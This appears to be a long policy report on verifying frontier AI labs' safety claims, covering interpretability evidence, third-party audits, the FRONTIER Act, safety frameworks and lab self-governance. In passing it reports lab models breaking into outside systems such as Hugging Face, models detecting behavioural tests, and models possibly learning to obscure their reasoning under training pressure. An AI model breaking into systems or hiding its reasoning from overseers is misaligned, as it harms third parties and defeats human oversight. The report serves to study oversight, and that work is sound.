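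*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, tests whether an explanation of a model's behaviour helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. The paper uses this test because researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's behaviour, so they can't check an explanation against it.

One case involved a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). Google's Gemma model misstated the range of numbers the function could produce in 26 of 30 answers. It did so in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently caused the error.

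The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs the agent saw only the conversation, while in others it could also use one of three tools that describe activations or answer questions about them. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and the result held with agents from three different companies.

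The tools often identified both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour produced an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour.

The tools still have some value, since the same kinds of tool had helped auditors find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that alter activations, because those come close to running the experiment. But their study shows that success on planted problems is weak evidence of success on natural ones, so a tool could pass a standard built around planted problems and still fail in ordinary use.

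Error rates would need a standard as well. Imagine a detector that reads activations, catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 1 in 10,000 answers is deceptive, then among a million answers:

100 deceptive answers × 95% = 95 correct alarms

999,900 honest answers × 1% = 9,999 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be right. The detector might still be useful for choosing which conversations to review, but a lab couldn't treat an alarm as proof of deception. An assessment that reports only the 95% would give readers far too much confidence in the detector.

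### Would an explainability requirement help now?

The best argument for requiring interpretability analysis is that models increasingly detect behavioural tests, and examining their internal workings might show whether they would behave the same way outside them. Labs also already cite interpretability to support their safety claims, and without rules they can publish only the favourable analyses.

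People who would rely on behavioural testing can answer that regulators often approve things nobody fully understands. Trials showed what lithium does to patients, and doctors have prescribed it for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still haven't established exactly how it works. Testing whether an AI model breaks into a computer measures the harm much more directly than a disputed reading of its activations.

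A pass mark could also make the evidence less reliable. Casper and Mindermann warn that if training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to obscure that reasoning. If a lab needed 90% on a hint test before release, the easiest way to pass might be to train the model to mention hints. That would raise the score but might not make the reasoning more faithful about anything else.

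Release decisions should therefore depend mainly on behavioural tests for now, and a minimum interpretability score would be premature. A reporting rule is easier to defend because it doesn't require agreement on what score is good enough. Barez and colleagues want anyone who presents a model's written reasoning as an explanation to test its faithfulness and publish the result. They would still use the reasoning for communication and monitoring. A similar rule for interpretability could require labs to report false alarms, failed analyses and whether another team reached the same conclusion.

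The loan applicant could get a more testable explanation sooner. If the bank tells them that £3,000 more income would have changed the decision, a checker can rerun the application with only that figure changed. Because language models give varying answers, the checker would need to run each version perhaps 30 times, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Each of their full investigations, which included several experiments, cost about $1 to $2. Two competent checkers would usually agree on the result, even if neither could explain what happened inside the model.

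The safety reviewer can't get the same assurance this way, because rerunning a case only answers questions that someone has thought to ask.

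## Who checks a lab's claims, and by what standard?

As of early December 2026, outsiders check some of frontier labs' claims, but no agreed standard sets out what these checks must cover or how good a lab's safety measures must be. An auditor could confirm that a lab followed its own safety framework, but two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether that framework was good enough.

### Internal reviews, invited testers and audits

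Suppose a lab announces that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and that only 30 employees can copy the weights. In an internal review, the lab's own staff check both claims. They can see everything, but they work for the company that wants to release the model.

The lab can also invite an outside organisation to test the model. The testers may spot problems that the staff missed, but they usually work through an API, a connection that lets them send the model requests and read its answers. They can test the claim about weapons this way, but they can't find out who can copy the weights. The lab can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish.

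An audit could cover both claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous work by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Part of the work is verifying specific claims. For the claim about the weights, the auditor might compare the list of permissions with the access logs and interview the administrators. The rest is evaluating the lab's systems and practices against relevant standards, which is much harder when those standards don't exist.

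Rival labs can test each other too, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk called for leading American and Chinese companies to test each other before every release. Rivals have the right skills and good reason to look hard for faults. But they have a commercial interest in the result, and two labs that test each other regularly might learn to go easy on each other.

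### What makes an auditor independent?

An auditor's independence depends largely on who pays, who sets the scope, who may publish the findings and who can dismiss the auditor.

If one lab provides most of an auditor's income, a harsh report puts the auditor's business at risk, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a cooling-off period for people who move between labs and auditors. They think someone other than the lab should pay for the most demanding audits. A fund that every lab pays into would be one way to do this.

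A lab that sets the scope of its own audit can leave out its riskiest model. If it also controls publication, it can suppress the findings, although it has good reason to remove details that would help an attacker. The auditor could instead send the full report to a regulator, and the lab could publish a redacted copy. A lab that can dismiss its auditor could replace a strict one with a lenient one the following year. Fixed terms and a duty to explain any early dismissal publicly would help.

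Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when an auditor depends on the company it checks for income. The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

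The accounting profession largely oversaw itself until 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The act gave a committee of a listed company's board, instead of its managers, the power to hire and dismiss the company's auditor. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms. But companies still pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues note that the profession has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest.

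Enron's auditor failed even though detailed accounting standards already existed. Frontier AI would need both detailed standards and oversight of its auditors, but it has neither.

### *Frontier AI Auditing* and its four levels

The January paper reviews outside assessment of frontier AI as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. Most assessments examined one model at one point in time, and few looked at how the company made decisions.

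Brundage and colleagues worry most about what they call abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a lab gives a false impression of the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known model, while a riskier one inside the company goes unexamined.
- The lab changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the finding no longer applies.
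- Each component is safe by itself, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still cause harm as part of an agent that works for hours with many tools.
- The public service is well defended, but the systems that store the weights are not.

Even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products, for example, would have missed the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

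The paper therefore proposes audits of the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit gives. A high level doesn't mean the lab is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
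|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months at least; partial access to models' internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
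| **AAL-3: high** | Several years; full access to models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

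Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control, and might mainly be used to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

AAL-1 is a low minimum. The auditor relies mostly on what the company says, and the paper concedes that people in some other fields wouldn't call this an audit. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

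At AAL-2 the auditor collects direct evidence but has to rely on samples. Suppose a lab made 100 safety decisions in a year and skipped a required step in five of them. If the auditor picks 20 at random, the chance of missing all five is:

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32, or about 32%

With a sample of 50, it falls to about 3%. An audit standard would therefore need to set minimum sample sizes, or two auditors could both report "no violations found" after very different amounts of work.

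At the lower levels, even $600,000 is less than 1% of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, so cost isn't the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues identify four bigger problems: audits could turn into box-ticking, qualified auditors are scarce, labs have weak incentives to take part, and the technology for the top two levels isn't ready.

One proposal for ensuring audit quality combines an accreditation programme with a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Insurers and government buyers could create demand for audits by asking for them. Labs also need safe ways to share secrets with auditors, such as hosting reviews on their own premises. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the evaluators' tests, but only on small models that weren't in commercial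 use.

Some of the paper's contributors would benefit from more auditing. METR and Apollo Research already assess models for labs, and UL Solutions sells testing and certification. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard to help insurers set terms. Fathom campaigns for licensed private verifiers, and AVERI, the institute that led the paper, promotes auditing. No contributor lists a frontier lab as an employer. The paper notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

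People who test models for a living are well placed to describe what access they lack, so these interests are little reason to doubt the paper's diagnosis. They are more reason to doubt its argument that private organisations should do most of the auditing under government oversight. The paper argues that governments struggle to recruit experts and keep up with the technology, and CAISI's small budget supports this, but government testers, unlike private auditors, don't need fees from the labs.

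### What could an auditor certify today?

Suppose a lab's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a biology test, and its new model scores 52%. An auditor can check that staff tested the version the lab released, that the score matches the logs, and that the right executive saw the score before approving the release. If all three are true, the auditor can certify that the lab followed its policy.

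The auditor can't certify that 60% was the right limit, and a lab with a limit of 90% could get an equally clean report. The same problem applies to the outside assessments that labs promised in the Accord.

An auditor can go a little further by checking whether the evidence supports the lab's own conclusion. If the framework requires the lab to rule out a success rate of 1%, the auditor can object that 50 trials without a success are too few. For this objection, people need to agree only on how confident the lab must be, not on how much risk is tolerable.

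A financial auditor can do more because accounting standards define, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. Even so, a clean report on a company's accounts doesn't mean the company is well run. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between the public, who often think an audit guarantees there was no fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. The word "audited" on an AI lab's website could mislead people in the same way.

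The parts of an auditing system therefore have to come in roughly this order. Someone first has to set criteria for labs, because auditors need something to measure labs against. An accreditor then needs criteria for auditors, which depend on what the audits involve. Once both sets of criteria exist, a regulator or customer can reasonably penalise a lab that fails an audit.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 followed in July 2025 with requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditor can check a certifier against ISO/IEC 42006 because ISO/IEC 42001 already defines what the certifier must assess. A similar scheme for frontier model safety would have to start with criteria for the models themselves.

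Auditors could already verify facts such as how many people can copy a lab's model weights or which models it uses internally, and these early audits would show which criteria work in practice. It is harder to justify licensing people to judge whether a framework is adequate before anyone has defined what adequate means.

### Appia's plan for assessment criteria

The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June to help fill this gap. Appia plans to publish open specifications for testing and auditing AI models, systems and their components. OpenAI, which helped found Appia, describes the aim in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* as turning international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that third parties can check.

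For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems. An Appia specification could list which records an assessor must see, which model versions those records must cover and how recent they must be. Two assessors would then be more likely to agree, and a company that builds on a lab's model could reuse the lab's evidence instead of commissioning its own.

But Appia can't take a limit on risk from a standard that doesn't contain one, so its members will have to set any pass mark for biological danger themselves. Nemko Digital, a certification company and founding member, reports that members write the specifications in working groups open to all of them. The founders it lists include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and companies that assess or insure AI products, but no regulator or consumer group. These companies have useful expertise, but the labs would help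 write the criteria for their own audits, and the assessors would help define a service they sell.

### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bipartisan bill that would have different outsiders check compliance and adequacy. It has two main tiers, based on a company's finances over the previous three years:

- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, would hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had followed their own frameworks.
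- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs.

The test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $5 billion a year, and the catastrophe people fear would cost $1 trillion. Two verifiers might estimate the yearly risk differently:

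1 in 1,000: $1 trillion × 0.001 = $1 billion, so the model passes

1 in 100: $1 trillion × 0.01 = $10 billion, so the model fails

There is no accident record to show which estimate is better. Under the bill, each IVO would propose its own methods when it applies for a licence, and a new Under Secretary for AI Security could approve the plan only after finding every element adequate. This official would therefore set much of the missing standard by writing the rules, due within 180 days, and by approving or rejecting plans.

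Supporters see this as an advantage. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing verifiers keeps the system more flexible than writing detailed technical standards into law would. Fathom wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods. But labs would choose and pay their own verifiers, so the verifiers might also compete by being lenient.

The bill has some protections against this. An IVO would have to show its independence from the AI industry, and couldn't leave material information out of its reports. It would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't suppress a bad result. The lab would publish a redacted version, and officials could challenge the redactions. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the lab and recommended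 the right fixes.

Verifiers would also face less pressure to be strict for two other reasons. The sections on licensing and verification don't specify who may dismiss an IVO, so the regulations would need to prevent labs from replacing strict ones. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without some immunity, but this much would leave the Under Secretary to do most of the disciplining of IVOs.

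As introduced, the bill is also weak on what happens when a verifier finds a problem. A lab would have to describe its response within 14 days, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report. The verification section sets no fine for rejecting a recommended fix, though regulations could make some fixes mandatory. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a renewable final order. A serious danger that wasn't yet imminent might lead only to a critical report.

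Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined revisions on 19 November that would address this. They would let federal officials order labs to correct inadequate safeguards and would expand independent verification, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). They would also leave stronger state laws in force, whereas the original bill would have barred states from adding their own audit duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not released the full revised text by 29 November.

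The bill will expire if it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December.

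*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Mandatory auditing could therefore return even if the FRONTIER Act expires.

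### Internal audit

Labs could also strengthen their own checks without waiting for Congress. An internal audit function is a company team that reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it examines. Banks and listed companies usually have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes that the team review three layers: the models, the systems around them (such as weight security and monitoring) and the company's governance.

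Findings about models go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. By a 2024 estimate, major models came out about 110 days apart. At that rate, a lab that audited its models once a year would have about three releases between audits. Rules about who can approve a release change more slowly, so auditors could check them less often.

The proposal favours an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists when necessary, which limits how many outsiders see the most sensitive information. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it doesn't require an internal audit team.

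Internal auditors have much better access than most outsiders, but the lab employs them, and they mostly check it against its own rules. Their records might be their greatest value to the public, because an outside auditor could later use them to test the lab's claims.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Evaluators who arrive three weeks before a release see a nearly finished model, but over a year inside the lab they could see how it trained the model, which warnings staff raised and how managers responded. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify whether labs kept their safety commitments. His outline for legislation in November included placing evaluators inside labs.

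OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. The text introduced in July requires continuing assessment and timely access on request, which an IVO could arrange without placing anyone permanently inside the company. Rubio-Licht, citing Politico, describes the bill as requiring labs to embed outside evaluators in their development processes, which is more specific than the text.

By December 2026, the clearest public examples of lasting access involved governments. CAISI's voluntary agreements with five companies, for example, cover models before and after release. The best-known private assessments, such as Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra and METR's review of Anthropic's report, each covered a particular model or document. Other evaluators may have longer arrangements, but outsiders can't compile a reliable list of them because contracts are often confidential and labs don't always name their evaluators.

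Giving outside testers access also does little if a lab can ignore their findings. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants standards for measurement, ways to report failed safety checks to people outside the company, and a duty for companies to fix the problems.

Labs could end the secrecy about outside evaluators' access now by publishing each evaluator's name, how long the arrangement lasts, which models and records it covers, who pays, what the evaluator may publish and who can end the arrangement. This would let outsiders judge how independent the evaluators are without revealing how to attack a model.

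## How well do labs govern themselves without outside standards?

Frontier labs have a mixed record of governing themselves. Some have delayed models or let outside evaluators into their offices when no law required it. The same companies have weakened some of their most important promises, and outsiders usually can't check how well they keep the rest.

Self-governance means that labs write, apply and check their own rules, alone or together. The safety frameworks are the main example, and labs added several joint pledges in autumn 2026.

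### The case for self-governance

Supporters of self-governance point out that labs know the most about their own models. A lab has the training logs, the unreleased versions and the people who built them, while a regulator may see only the finished product. The break-ins of summer 2026 partly support this, since Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records.

A lab can fail to examine information it already holds. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and noticed only after the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders can also catch up quickly once a lab lets them in. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic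 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The labs' advantage over outsiders is therefore largely their access to information, which a law could give to others.

Speed is a better argument for self-governance. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluators with employee-like access, and METR staff had that access by October. The first harmonised European standard under the AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's request. But a lab that sets its own rules can also weaken them within weeks.

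Supporters also argue that a careless lab will lose customers, staff and investors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

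This is one executive's account of his own company, but it's plausible because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. It also fits the spread of safety frameworks from one company in 2023 to twelve by 2025, although governments helped by asking for them at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

The evidence that labs lose business after a failure is weaker. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between July and September 2026. On 19 November it completed the largest stock market flotation on record, raising $81 billion, so investors evidently didn't expect the incidents to cost it much. One likely reason is that the harm fell on other organisations. A customer who likes a coding tool has little direct reason to drop it when the model behind it breaks into someone else's database. Customers also can't easily choose the safer lab, because there is no common test for comparing them.

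In the same essay, Amodei calls for legislation and, as thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, warns against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

### The case against it

The main objection to self-governance is that labs judge their own safety while competing with each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to this dilemma from game theory. Suppose two labs each decide whether to spend three months on extra safety work. If both do, both models are safer and neither lab falls behind the other. If only one does, the other takes some of its customers. Each lab therefore does better commercially by skipping the work, whatever its rival decides. As a result, both skip it, even if they would both prefer that both did it.

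Employees of frontier AI companies describe the same pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them signed, says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

Labs do sometimes pause work despite competition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause its training, and OpenAI paused work again over Astra in August. Both pauses held up OpenAI's work, and no rival had to pause too. But the August one lasted only about three and a half weeks, so it is little guide to whether a lab would stop for a year if the evidence called for it.

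A second objection is that labs choose what to disclose. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The labs feared losing trade secrets. That concern is reasonable, since details of how a model works can be both commercially valuable and relevant to its risks, but it also gives labs a respectable reason to withhold facts that would embarrass them.

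Critics also point out that a lab can rewrite its own rules when they become inconvenient. How serious this is depends partly on how much the rules originally committed the lab to.

### What twelve safety frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed comparison so far. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With each score, they gave quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

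The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 20% and 60%, their averages would be 45% and 40%, but the peer ceiling would be 70%, the average of 80% and 60%.

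| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance:** who decides, who checks and who can object | 20% | 75% |
| **Treatment:** safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| **Identification:** finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| **Analysis and evaluation:** tolerable risk and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Even the highest score for analysis was low, which suggests that nobody has solved that problem yet. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

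Lack of knowledge is a much poorer excuse for weak governance, because other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and labs could appoint them without any advance in AI science. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The study also looked at how binding each commitment was. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification. Readers can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat if there is no record of changes.

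These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether they keep those promises or how well their safeguards work, so a lab could score highly and ignore its own framework. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Campos, helped write this study. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so the differences between companies are more informative than the 18% figure.

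Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, and OpenAI is replacing its own. Meta and xAI also published fuller versions of theirs in the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

That index is the closest thing to a later set of scores. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its Summer 2026 edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies in each area, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall results and those for the two areas closest to self-governance. An A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

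| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C | C | C- |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D- |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
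| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

The nine companies' grades range from B to F, and this spread matters more than the top grade. Knowledge and reputation alone don't explain it, because they would give all nine similar reasons to govern themselves well. Nationality doesn't explain it either, since the three companies with failing overall grades come from the United States, China and Europe. An industry that relies on self-governance depends on its least careful member, because a catastrophe at one lab would harm people who never dealt with it.

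The Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

The seven experts who graded the companies each decided how to weigh the evidence, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Some indicators, such as watermarking and military use, have little to do with whether a lab follows its own safety rules. Others measure cooperation with the Institute, including whether a company answered its survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but the other four didn't, and a poor grade for any of those four may partly reflect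 that. The evidence also predates most of the disclosures about models breaking into outside systems, which might have lowered some of the highest grades.

Both assessments rely mainly on published material, and labs can reply, with some justification, that they do more than they publish. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead by doing so. A score based on the wording of a framework wouldn't reflect a decision like that.

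But a lab's unpublished practices can also be worse than its published ones. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. A lab can also abandon a precaution it never announced without anyone noticing. A lab that wants credit for private precautions can let an evaluator confirm them without publishing the details.

### Promises kept, changed and dropped

The record of individual promises is more useful than any score, because it shows what labs did when a commitment became expensive or awkward.

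Anthropic largely kept its promise on embedded evaluators. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report on NDTV. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

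The access excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and the model's architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access, which OpenAI also made, has not been fully kept in practice. That criticism is fair, but these evaluators still see far more than people who test a model only through an API.

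A lab's commitment can change without much public notice. In its first framework, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. The definition was to include dangerous capabilities and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching that level. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the fourth-level tests, as Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

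Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. The main list of changes on its website omitted the removal of the original promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page showed it. Anthropic had disclosed the change and may have had good reasons for it. But the promise would have required the company to finish some work before releasing a model, and Anthropic dropped the promise before the model came out.

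The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military use of their models and gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still refuses some uses, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and has lost government business as a result.

Joint promises have lasted longer, partly because they are vaguer. According to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023 to internal and external testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, protection against insiders, and a forum for developing and adopting shared standards. The Frontier Model Forum followed within days, but more than three years later its members have no common pass mark.

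### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wants the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

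The company also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety, security and alignment work is exempt.

The November delay is some of the best evidence for self-governance. It doesn't depend on anyone else, whereas in June Anthropic had discussed only a coordinated slowdown that other leading labs would have to join, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

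The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate that the 42-day delay postpones these capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of its length. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's research hardly slows during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

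By the same method, a 14-day wait after every new model would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI automated more research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

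These are uncertain forecasts about technology that doesn't exist yet. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and the group favours a much longer pause than Anthropic does. The forecast also measures postponement, which wasn't the delay's main purpose. Even if it postponed nothing, the delay would be worthwhile if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal. A longer delay wouldn't have been worth much more if security barely improved.

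Outsiders can't yet tell which of these happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The newsletter also found that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. The announcement is therefore less new, but it is also more believable because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Securities law provided a check that Anthropic's own safety policy doesn't. METR's staff could provide a better check by confirming the dates and what changed.

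The delay also didn't visibly hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although some funds had to buy them that day because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes. If investors will accept a six-week delay, competition may restrict labs less than they fear. But Anthropic kept selling its existing models throughout, so the delay didn't test whether a lab would give up much current revenue.

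Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The November delay was still ad hoc, because no published rule required it and none requires Anthropic to delay the model after next.

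### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is meant to make self-governance more uniform. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

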